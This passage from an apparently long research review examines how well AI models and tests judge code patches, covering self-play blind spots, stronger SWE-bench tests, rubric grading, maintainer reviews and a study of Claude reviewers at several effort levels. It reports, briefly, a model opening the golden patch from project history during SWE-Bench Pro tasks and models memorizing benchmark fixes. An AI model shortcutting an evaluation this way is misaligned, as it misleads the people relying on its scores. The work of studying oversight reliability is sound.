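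RPR is probably more useful for oversight. It averages 64% over the sixteen pairings, so roughly a third of the reviewers' tests failed on the golden patch. Without a golden patch to screen them out, a developer would have received those tests as objections.

### Self-play: consistency or shared blind spots

When a model reviewed its own patches, the win rate was between 91% and 100%. Xu and colleagues read this as "strong internal alignment" between a model's patches and its tests. These win rates average 96%, compared with 94% between different models, but Gemini's patches did worse against its own tests than against any other model's.

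Agreement between a model's patch and its tests also does not clearly show that the patch is correct, since both may rest on the same misreading of the issue. *Who Verifies the Builder?* calls this a common-mode failure. It argues that a separate test writer helps only if it does not inherit the misreading, for example from the first agent's code, and that using the same model may preserve the problem even in a separate session. In self-play, SwingArena's reviewer reads the patch and is the same model that wrote it, so it can pick up the mistake from either source.

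Several experiments suggest that this happens. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models appeared to solve programming problems up to 40% more often when judged by test inputs and expected outputs they had written themselves than when judged by the real tests. The gap shrank to at most 5% when the expected outputs came from known correct solutions, so much of the problem seems to be that the models were wrong about what the program should do. The models' tests still caught some of their own errors.

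Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that fault detection was only 14% when a model wrote tests after faulty code, significantly lower than when it wrote them independently. In the earlier experiments on hidden patches, however, hiding the patch made tests worse, so writing tests independently may work less well when the test writer needs the code to understand the task.

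Newer models have the same problem. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the researchers ran each suite on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request. Suites by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the correct implementation in only 56% of cases and failed just 13% of the wrong ones, so they were apparently more likely to accept the model's own mistakes than a person's correct code. The 13% figure is based on seven repositories, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites failed 84% of wrong implementations but passed the correct one in only 42% of cases.

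*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that models are especially likely to miss their own errors. It used each model's tests to screen every model's repairs to code after changes in the software that code depends on. Tests let through 16% of wrong repairs when the same model had written the test and the repair, and 19% when different models had. The test writer's ability mattered more than whether it had also written the repair. Tests by Qwen3-8B, a small model, let through 24% of wrong repairs, compared with 7% for tests by GPT-5.6-luna.

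It seems clear that models' tests miss many of their own mistakes, but much less clear that another model of similar ability would catch them. The test writers in *Accepted but Wrong* also appear to have worked without seeing the repairs, unlike SwingArena's reviewers. A two-point difference in an unexplained win rate cannot show what self-play does in SwingArena. To find out, Xu and colleagues would need to identify the wrong patches and compare how many each reviewer caught.

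### What the failures say about tests as judges

Xu and colleagues sorted 100 failed trials into four groups:

| Cause of failure | Trials |
|---|---|
| Incomplete changes across several files | 31 |
| Excerpts that did not match the place needing the fix | 26 |
| Violations of style, security or performance standards | 24 |
| Fragile or unreliable tests | 19 |

In the first two groups, the submitter usually left the job unfinished or worked in the wrong place, so a test failure was justified. The other two groups, 43 trials in all, are harder to interpret. A fragile test can fail whatever the patch does. A style violation may justify sending a patch back, but it does not mean the program gives wrong results. A security fault might be more serious than the original bug. A single pass or fail result does not distinguish these cases, so a person would need to know which check failed and why.

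The percentages are rough because they come from 100 trials. The share of fragile tests, for example, could plausibly be from about 11% to 27%. Each trial also received only one label, even though a model may leave a fix incomplete because the search did not retrieve the other files. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues attribute about 15% of failures to the search missing critical code, compared with 26% here. They may have used a narrower definition there, but they do not explain the difference.

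Xu and colleagues inspected only failures, so their analysis cannot measure how often a wrong patch passed. Passing a wrong patch is the more worrying error for oversight, because nothing prompts anyone to look at the patch again.

### Measuring strictness and assertiveness properly

Researchers comparing reviewers' strictness should give every reviewer the same patches and know which ones are correct. In SwingArena, each reviewer writes tests for whatever patch it receives, so a reviewer that receives worse patches may look stricter.

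The results should then separate strictness from discrimination. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, does this with two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

For a code reviewer, H is the share of wrong patches it rejects and F is the share of correct patches it rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong patches from correct ones. A more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains for models that oversee others' recommendations.

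The hypothetical reviewer introduced at the start (H = 75%, F = 10%) has a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.3, so it discriminates fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting. The reviewer that rejected 75% of patches at random has a d′ of zero and a c of about −0.7.

These formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among correct patches as among wrong ones, which may be false. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends collecting confidence ratings, because each confidence level can serve as a cut-off. Plotting H against F at each cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without assuming equal variation. SwingArena's prompts include a five-level confidence scale, but Xu and colleagues report no results by level.

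If reviewers write tests, researchers could run them all on one large pool of patches. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) did something similar with about 262,000 model-written tests. On average, 37% of the generated programs failed a given test, but most tests fell into one of two groups, those that most programs passed and those that most programs failed. A test that most programs fail is strict, but researchers would need separate failure rates for correct and wrong patches to tell whether it is also fair.

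Assertiveness is harder to measure because it includes both how much a submitter changes and how confident it must be before submitting. Counting changed lines is not enough to measure the first, since some issues need large fixes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) instead checks whether a patch is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single part makes the tests fail. This check takes one test run per part, whereas finding the smallest possible patch could require testing a vast number of combinations.

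Whether a patch counts as 1-minimal depends on how its changes are divided into parts and which tests are used. For the Django username bug, Grosse's suggested fix replaced `^` with `\A` and `$` with `\Z` in both validators. This patch is 1-minimal if each changed line counts as one part, because restoring either line brings back a bug. If each changed symbol counts separately, both uses of `\A` are unnecessary. If the tests covered only one validator, the correct change to the other would also look unnecessary. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* therefore recommends reporting which tests were used and measuring the human developer's patch in the same way.

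Researchers would have to let a submitter decline in order to measure how sure it needs to be before it submits a patch. SwingArena's output format calls for edits every time. A better experiment would include issues that can't be solved with the information in the available code, and reports that need no change, such as complaints about intended behaviour. The formulas for d′ and c would then apply to the submitter. H would be how often it submits a patch when it should, and F would be how often it submits one when it should not. A more negative c would mean a more assertive submitter, whether or not its patches were good.

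## Deciding which patches are correct: stronger tests and expert rubrics

The labels that mark patches as correct or wrong come from tests, experts or both, and mistakes in the labels distort a reviewer's score. Suppose researchers give a perfect reviewer 50 patches labelled wrong, 10 of which are actually correct. The reviewer accepts those 10, so its measured false acceptance rate is 20%.

### Passing patches that behave differently from the golden patch

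*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that three coding tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. One patch apparently made Django encode session data in a form that its existing decoding function could not read.

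Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write tests that pass on the golden patch and fail on the tool's patch, or the reverse. They found such tests for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the golden patch and the test results.

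They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. They assumed that the 77 patches were typical and counted only clear errors, so the true share could be much higher.

### How SWE-ABS builds stronger tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to strengthen the benchmark's tests. Their two-stage method gives the model the issue, the golden patch and the original tests.

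In the first stage, GPT-5 writes new tests, including tests of unusual cases. It then looks for tests that depend on details of the golden patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patch or depend on it. If the tests never run some of these lines, GPT-5 adds tests that do.

The second stage looks for mistakes that the tests miss, since a test can run a line without checking that it gives the right result. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the golden patch, called mutants, that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the golden patch. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the new tests too, GPT-5 writes a test that the golden patch passes and the mutant fails.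 If a mutant behaves the same but fails, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

One task asks for a change in how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, and the golden patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords. Yu and colleagues added a test with non-text passwords, such as a number, and 25 patches that had skipped the conversion failed it. Their summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so even in this example one could argue that the patches were correct.

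Yu and colleagues ran their stronger tests on 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

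Much of the improvement came from asking GPT-5 for more tests. In 190 of the 500 tasks, its initial tests caught at least one patch that had passed the benchmark's own tests, compared with 251 for the full method. The original tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were no better. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points under the stronger tests, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

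### How many of the rejections are right

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, but the 19.78% figure measures how often the new tests disagree with the old ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that adding tests can never increase the number of patches that pass. A lower score therefore does not show that the new tests are right.

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks (10.6%) had tests tied to details of the golden patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the main results. They call 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with a faulty test. A false-negative rate would be the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which is unknown.

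The repaired tests may still be too strict. The 53 tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. Without those 501 rejections, the new tests would have rejected 15.2% of the patches. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. All their categories are types of error, so the analysis does not show how many of the 100 were correct.

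These doubts apply to any study that uses the labels. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) changed 11 of 90 labels after rechecking them. They still counted 55 patches as wrong, but for 32 of those, the issue may not require what the failing test checks.

Stronger tests can also reveal people's labeling mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an older study in which new tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that had been labeled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, and the other six flags were false alarms.

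### Tests that demand one particular fix

Suppose an issue says that a program's export command crashes when the output folder does not exist, and that the command should stop with a clear error instead. The golden patch adds a helper function, `check_output_folder`, and makes the command display the message "Output folder not found: reports". One of its tests calls the helper by name, and another runs the command and requires that exact message.

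Another submitter puts the check in the export command and displays "The folder 'reports' does not exist". This patch does everything the issue asked for, but it fails both tests. A fairer test would run the command with a missing folder and check that it stops with an error that names the folder. That test would still fail a patch whose error is clear but doesn't name the folder.

Someone who writes tests from a single fix can easily mistake its incidental details for requirements. The golden patch passes both strict tests, so SwingArena's check would not reveal the problem, but a second correct patch with a different design would reveal it. SWE-ABS creates some alternatives by altering the golden patch, so they probably keep much of its design.

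Real benchmarks contain similar tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one that requires the exact wording of a warning. Developers agreed on that wording only while discussing the fix, and the submitter never sees that discussion.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests enforced unstated details of this kind in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed, so these problems are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole.

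Weak tests may be harder to notice than overly strict ones. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, did so in only 4.1%.

### Judging patches with a rubric

Experts can consider requirements that tests miss, but they often disagree. Shi, Wei and colleagues studied this problem at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025). Three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. Before judging, each wrote a rubric for every bug, listing what a valid fix must do.

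They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of patches on which raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each calls a patch valid. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three researchers had a kappa of 0.31. Three new raters who judged the same patches using shared rubrics had a kappa of 0.66.

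Shi and colleagues then tested whether a model could apply such rubrics. They used 50 bugs that Google's automatic checkers had found, such as reading a value before setting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the golden patch. One developer edited the draft and a second checked the edits. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, usually to remove unnecessary demands. In ten cases, the draft had followed the golden patch too closely and would have ruled out other good fixes.

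Gemini used the finished rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. All the patches had passed the test that originally failed because of the bug. Three of the researchers rated each patch with the same rubric, without seeing Gemini's verdict. They agreed on 81 patches from the start and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Of the 115 patches, they judged 44 valid and 71 invalid.

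Gemini matched the consensus on 78% of patches, compared with about 49% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.57. On the 81 unanimous patches, kappa was 0.75. Precision, the share of accepted patches that were valid, was 0.65 on all patches and 0.80 on the unanimous ones. Recall, the share of valid patches that Gemini accepted, was 0.93 on all patches and 0.94 on the unanimous ones. The table shows the patch counts these rates imply.

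| Raters' first verdicts | Valid, accepted | Valid, rejected | Invalid, accepted | Invalid, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (81 patches) | 33 | 2 | 8 | 38 |
| Divided (34 patches) | 8 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| All (115 patches) | 41 | 3 | 22 | 49 |

Gemini was lenient. It rejected 7% of the valid patches but accepted 31% of the invalid ones. A developer could rely on most of its rejections, since 49 of the 52 were right, but would have to check the patches it accepted. Of the 34 patches the raters disagreed on, it judged only 19 correctly and accepted 14 of the 25 invalid ones.

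The human edits to the rubrics made a large difference. With Gemini's unedited drafts, kappa on all 115 patches fell from 0.57 to 0.38, mainly because the grading model rejected many more valid patches. Giving the grading model the golden patch instead of a rubric produced a kappa of 0.39.

### What disagreement among experts means for a judge

A kappa of 0.57 looks less poor when compared with the experts' own scores. Their first verdicts agreed with the final consensus at an average kappa of 0.76, even though they had the advantage of helping to form it. When experts disagree, an automated judge's score partly depends on whether its verdicts match the labels of one particular group, and another group might have reached a different consensus.

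The raters disagreed on 34 patches, but only two of those disagreements were about whether the code worked. In 15, a rater had overlooked something in the rubric. A model that checked the whole rubric could avoid such mistakes, although 10 of Gemini's 25 errors were of this kind. The other 17 disagreements concerned unclear rubrics or changes beyond what the fix needed. A more capable judge would not necessarily settle these, because someone first has to decide what the rule is.

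A shared rubric also makes raters more consistent, but not necessarily right. One example in the paper requires the patch to set a missing value in a particular place. Setting it elsewhere would presumably also fix the bug, so this requirement resembles a test that requires a particular helper name. Gemini rejected 219 of a larger set of 504 patches that had passed the bug's test. About 61% of the reasons it gave were that a patch didn't meet a specific rubric requirement, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such patches might still fix the bug.

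The raters were also among the paper's authors, and they judged only certain kinds of bug in Google's code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an earlier study in which raters also disagreed. Five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. We still have little evidence about how well models judge patches, since He and colleagues found only five studies on this among the 42 they reviewed.

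### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

The practical question for a project is whether its maintainers would accept a patch. The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, which people had written, but METR did not tell them which ones these were.

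Hiding a patch's source matters because reviewers may treat AI patches differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a revision without asking for an explanation once it had passed CI. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI revision this way than the human one, and 21 were more willing.

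METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of noise in the verdicts and divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, which implies that maintainers accepted just under 40% of the passing patches.

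The adjustment is uncertain because there were only 47 golden patches, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some golden patches, which would make the human baseline too high. They had no CI results, though METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

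A maintainer's rejection also does not always mean the code gives wrong results. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style or ignoring the project's standards. This is one reason METR's maintainers rejected a much larger share of passing patches than SWE-ABS did. A reviewer that rejects working but badly written code would look too strict under test-based labels but might look right under maintainers' labels.

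METR also checked whether the benchmark's tests were rejecting good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That proportion is far below the share of flawed tasks OpenAI found in its audit of harder tasks.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, grades patches with hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers that covers correctness, style and project conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Cognition, which sells coding agents, acknowledges that rubric grading is subjective and says it tests the rubrics for weaknesses. These labels may be better than those from a single fix, but they depend on people who know the code well. Nobody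 could write or check such a rubric with the same confidence for a patch that no person understands.

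## Claude reviewers judging patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Once stronger tests have identified the plausible-but-wrong patches, researchers can measure how many of them a reviewer catches. Shen and colleagues did this in November 2026 with three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5. They wanted to know how much effort a reviewer needs to catch these patches. More effort helped, but every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort setting.

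Two of the three researchers have a commercial or professional interest in the results. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that requires a model to approve each code change before the developer can push it to a shared project, and Zhang is a member of the Trust My Bot project. The results are unfavourable to such reviews, so bias in their favour is less of a worry. Opus 5.5 also computed the statistics and drafted the paper, and the researchers reviewed its work.

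### What the effort setting changes

Claude models have an effort setting with five levels, from low to max. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that the setting affects how long a model reasons, how many files it reads and how much it verifies. Hallie advises developers to raise the effort if a model made a mistake because it skipped a file or did not run the tests, and to switch to a more capable model if it clearly tried and still failed.

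Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", where tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write. At lower levels, a model may skip reasoning entirely on problems that look simple, which is a risk with patches chosen because they look right. The default is medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high for Sonnet 5.5. The same level can mean different amounts of work in different models.

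### How the experiment worked

Each model reviewed the same 90 Django patches once each at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Coding agents had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, and all 90 had passed the benchmark's tests. According to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The agents almost certainly used older and weaker models than Opus 5.5, so the experiment does not test whether Opus can oversee a more capable system.

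Shen and colleagues gave the reviewer the issue text and a copy of Django's code with the patch applied. They withheld the golden patch, the tests used for scoring, the label and anything the submitter had written about its patch. The reviewer could read files, run commands and write its own tests. The researchers instructed it in the prompt to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. It could mention other concerns, such as style, in its feedback.

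The reviewer had no internet access apart from its connection to the model. This precaution is especially important in a study of effort, because a reviewer that could look up the answer might seem to improve with effort just by looking it up more often. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the project's history could reveal the golden patch. The model opened that patch in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest level tested. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest level fell from 77% to 59%.

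For Opus, Shen and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and planned analysis publicly before the main reviews began. This makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the best result. They had three hypotheses:

- High effort accepts fewer wrong patches than low effort.
- Medium effort accepts at most 15 percentage points more of the wrong patches than high effort.
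- Medium effort costs at least 30% less than high effort.

The researchers did not preregister the Sonnet and Haiku studies, and decided to test these hypotheses on them only after collecting the data. Those results are therefore exploratory, as are all the results below about strict tests, memory and the reviewers' reasons.

Shen and colleagues also departed from the Opus study's plan in an important way by correcting labels after the reviews. They changed eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Correcting labels then can favour the reviewer, but they checked all 90 labels using written rules, and the verdicts on the hypotheses were the same with the original labels.

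### How many wrong patches each model accepted

The table shows the results with the corrected labels. The last two columns give discrimination (d′, higher is better) and strictness (c, lower is stricter), calculated from these rates with the earlier formulas.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
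| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents | 0.8 | 1.2 |
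| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents | 1.2 | 0.6 |

High effort reduced false acceptances in every model. To test whether this was chance, Shen and colleagues looked only at the wrong patches on which low and high effort disagreed. At high effort, Opus caught 13 patches that it had missed at low effort, and missed one that it had caught at low effort. If effort made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this favourable to high effort would occur about once in a thousand tries. Haiku's split was 16 to 1. Sonnet's was 12 to 3, which just missed the threshold for significance, which Shen and colleagues had made stricter because they were testing several hypotheses.

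Medium effort matched high effort only for Opus. The two levels disagreed on three wrong patches, and in the 95% confidence interval medium is at most 11 points behind high, within the 15-point limit. The gap could plausibly be as large as 23 points for Sonnet and 27 for Haiku. Medium effort reduced the typical cost by 51% for Haiku, 39% for Sonnet and 20% for Opus, less than the 30% predicted for Opus.

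The reviewers lean towards accepting patches in all nine settings. Looking only at false acceptances can mislead. Between low and medium effort, Haiku caught eight more wrong patches but also rejected five more correct ones, so it became stricter but worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones. Between medium and high effort, it got better at telling them apart, while its strictness barely changed. These estimates are rough because there were only 35 correct patches. Opus's false rejection rate of 6%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

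The models accepted every patch they reviewed without reasoning. At low effort, Opus accepted 12 correct and six wrong patches this way. It ran no tests from the command line in 23 of its 90 low-effort reviews, and Sonnet ran none in 34. A reviewer that barely checks a patch has few chances to object to a correct one, so the low rate of false rejections at low effort is weak evidence of good judgment.

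Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and all 20 verdicts stayed the same. The true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%. They did not repeat any Sonnet or Haiku reviews.

The benefit of effort also varies between models in other kinds of judging. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the reference grades 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at its highest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 84% of the time at both its default and high settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a small review budget catches a large share of known bugs. A team choosing an effort level would need to test it on its own model and code.

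### What an extra catch costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Sonnet costs half as much. Haiku costs 10 cents and 50 cents for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a fortieth of the price of Opus. A Haiku review at high effort still cost about a twelfth as much as an Opus review at medium effort, because Haiku produced more tokens, with a median of about 7,100 compared with 2,200 for Opus.

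Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort, at about 41 cents per extra catch. At high effort it caught only one more, for $2.30. The same increases in effort cost 12 and 30 cents per extra catch for Sonnet, and 2 and 5 cents for Haiku. Even $2.30 would buy only a few minutes of an engineer's time, so for many projects the wrong patches that remain will matter more than the cost of the review.

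Haiku at high effort did surprisingly well for its price. It rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium effort. Two of Haiku's 90 verdicts at that setting were unreadable, and Shen and colleagues counted them as rejections. The sample is too small to show whether the two settings are equally good.

The two reviewers mostly caught the same patches. Both stopped the same 22 wrong patches, whereas about 14 would be expected at these catch rates if their misses were independent. A second Claude reviewer therefore adds less protection than its catch rate suggests.

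Using Haiku and Opus together would still have caught some wrong patches that one reviewer alone missed. If a project had rejected every patch that either reviewer rejected, it would have caught 34 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected four to six of the 35 correct ones. If Haiku had gone first and Opus had reviewed only the patches Haiku accepted, the cost would have been roughly 7 cents per patch, less than using Opus for all of them. These results are calculated from the published counts, and a team would need to test the combination on new patches before relying on it.

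### From error rates to the patches a project merges

More than half of the patches in the experiment were wrong by design, so the acceptance rates alone do not show how good a project's merged code would be. If w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, then:

share of accepted patches that are correct = (1 − w)(1 − false rejection rate) ÷ [(1 − w)(1 − false rejection rate) + w × false acceptance rate]

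Shen and colleagues set w at 16.7%, the share of test-passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. The table applies the formula to 1,000 patches reviewed by Opus at high effort, then again to a case where half the patches are wrong.

| | 16.7% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches submitted | 833 | 500 |
| Correct patches accepted | 785 | 471 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 76 | 227 |
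| Correct share without a reviewer | 83.3% | 50% |
| Correct share of accepted patches | 91.2% | 67.5% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 66% | 91% |

At the realistic rate, the reviewer removes just over half of the wrong patches, which is useful. Of the patches it accepts, 91.2% are correct; at low effort, the figure would be 87.5%. Much of the 91.2% is due to the submitters, since 83.3% of the patches were correct before review. A third of the reviewer's 139 rejections were mistaken.

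The 16.7% figure comes from the original SWE-ABS labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the error rates, which come from the corrected ones. It also describes patches that have already passed tests written for the accepted fix. A new patch in a real project is checked only against the tests that exist so far, so more of the patches that pass would probably be wrong, though some of the additional faults might be easier to spot. Models are worse at judging patches built to deceive, averaging only 55.4% accuracy in research that Shen and colleagues cite.

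### Whether the issue required what the tests checked

SWE-ABS tests can be too strict, so after the reviews Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required what the failing test checked. The table shows how many patches in each group the Opus reviewer accepted. Three patches have no failing test because the researchers found their faults by reading the code.

| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted at low | Accepted at medium | Accepted at high |
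|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| No failing test | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Opus at high effort missed only one of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement, but with so few patches, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Most of the false acceptances, and most of the improvement from higher effort, involved the 32 patches that failed a test the issue may not require them to pass. Without those patches, neither of the two accuracy hypotheses holds for any model. Opus still accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low (8 of 23, compared with 13), but chance could explain the difference. The smaller sample partly explains these results, since a real effect is harder to detect in 23 wrong patches than in 55.

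If the 32 patches are counted as correct instead of being left out, Opus's false acceptance rate falls from 57% at low effort to 35% at high effort, while its false rejection rate rises from 15% to 25%. Its d′ rises only from 0.9 to 1.1, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 under the main labels. This would mean that extra effort mostly made Opus stricter.

That reading is probably too harsh on the reviewer. A patch can go beyond what the issue literally requires and still contain a fault that a maintainer would want fixed. The classification also came only from the model under test, and no person checked it. Shen and colleagues recommend that people redo it. Until someone does, the 45% false acceptance rate for Opus is best read as a rate of disagreement with strict tests. Opus may miss real requirements considerably less often.

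### Memory of the golden patches

A model without internet access still has what it learned in training. To measure this, Shen and colleagues gave Opus the text of each issue, with no code, and asked it to write the golden patch. They counted only changed lines that did not already appear in the issue. Opus reproduced 67% of these lines overall, and all of them for 38 of 67 issues. They did not run this test on Sonnet or Haiku.

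Other models have memorized these tasks too. OpenAI found that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce a code comment from one golden patch word for word. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had people reveal each issue a little at a time and check the answers for details the models had not been given. Every model showed clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

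Memory seems to help submitters. Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing how it behaved. Success rates fell by 6 to 14 points. The same disguise did not lower success on issues newer than the models, which suggests it had mainly removed familiar clues. In an example from OpenAI, a strict test for one Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes while working on the task.

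One might expect a reviewer that remembers the golden patch to notice when another patch departs from it. Opus showed the opposite pattern. Model coders flagged 107 of its 270 reviews as ones in which memory of the fix was decisive or appeared in the final reasons. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in the flagged reviews and 46% in the others. The test of recall gave a similar result:

| Opus's recall of the golden patch | Wrong patches | Accepted at low | Accepted at medium | Accepted at high |
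|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 | 79% | 64% | 57% |
| Partial | 26 | 54% | 27% | 31% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who recognizes an issue may accept a patch because it resembles the remembered fix, without checking it against the issue and the code. A patch that omits one conversion or one special case would closely resemble the golden patch. But the submitters probably remembered many of the same fixes, so their wrong patches on famous issues may have been closer to correct and harder to fault. The data are consistent with both explanations. The recall groups are also unstable, since nine of the 67 issues changed group when Shen and colleagues repeated the test.

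These results make it hard to predict how the reviewers would do on private code, where there is no fix to remember. They might catch more wrong patches if remembering the fix had made them check less carefully. They might also reject more correct patches, because they could no longer recognize one by its similarity to a fix they remember. Shen and colleagues found that effort still seemed to help when they excluded every patch with a flagged review, but only 25 wrong patches and seven correct ones remained.

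### Finding a fault and deciding that it matters

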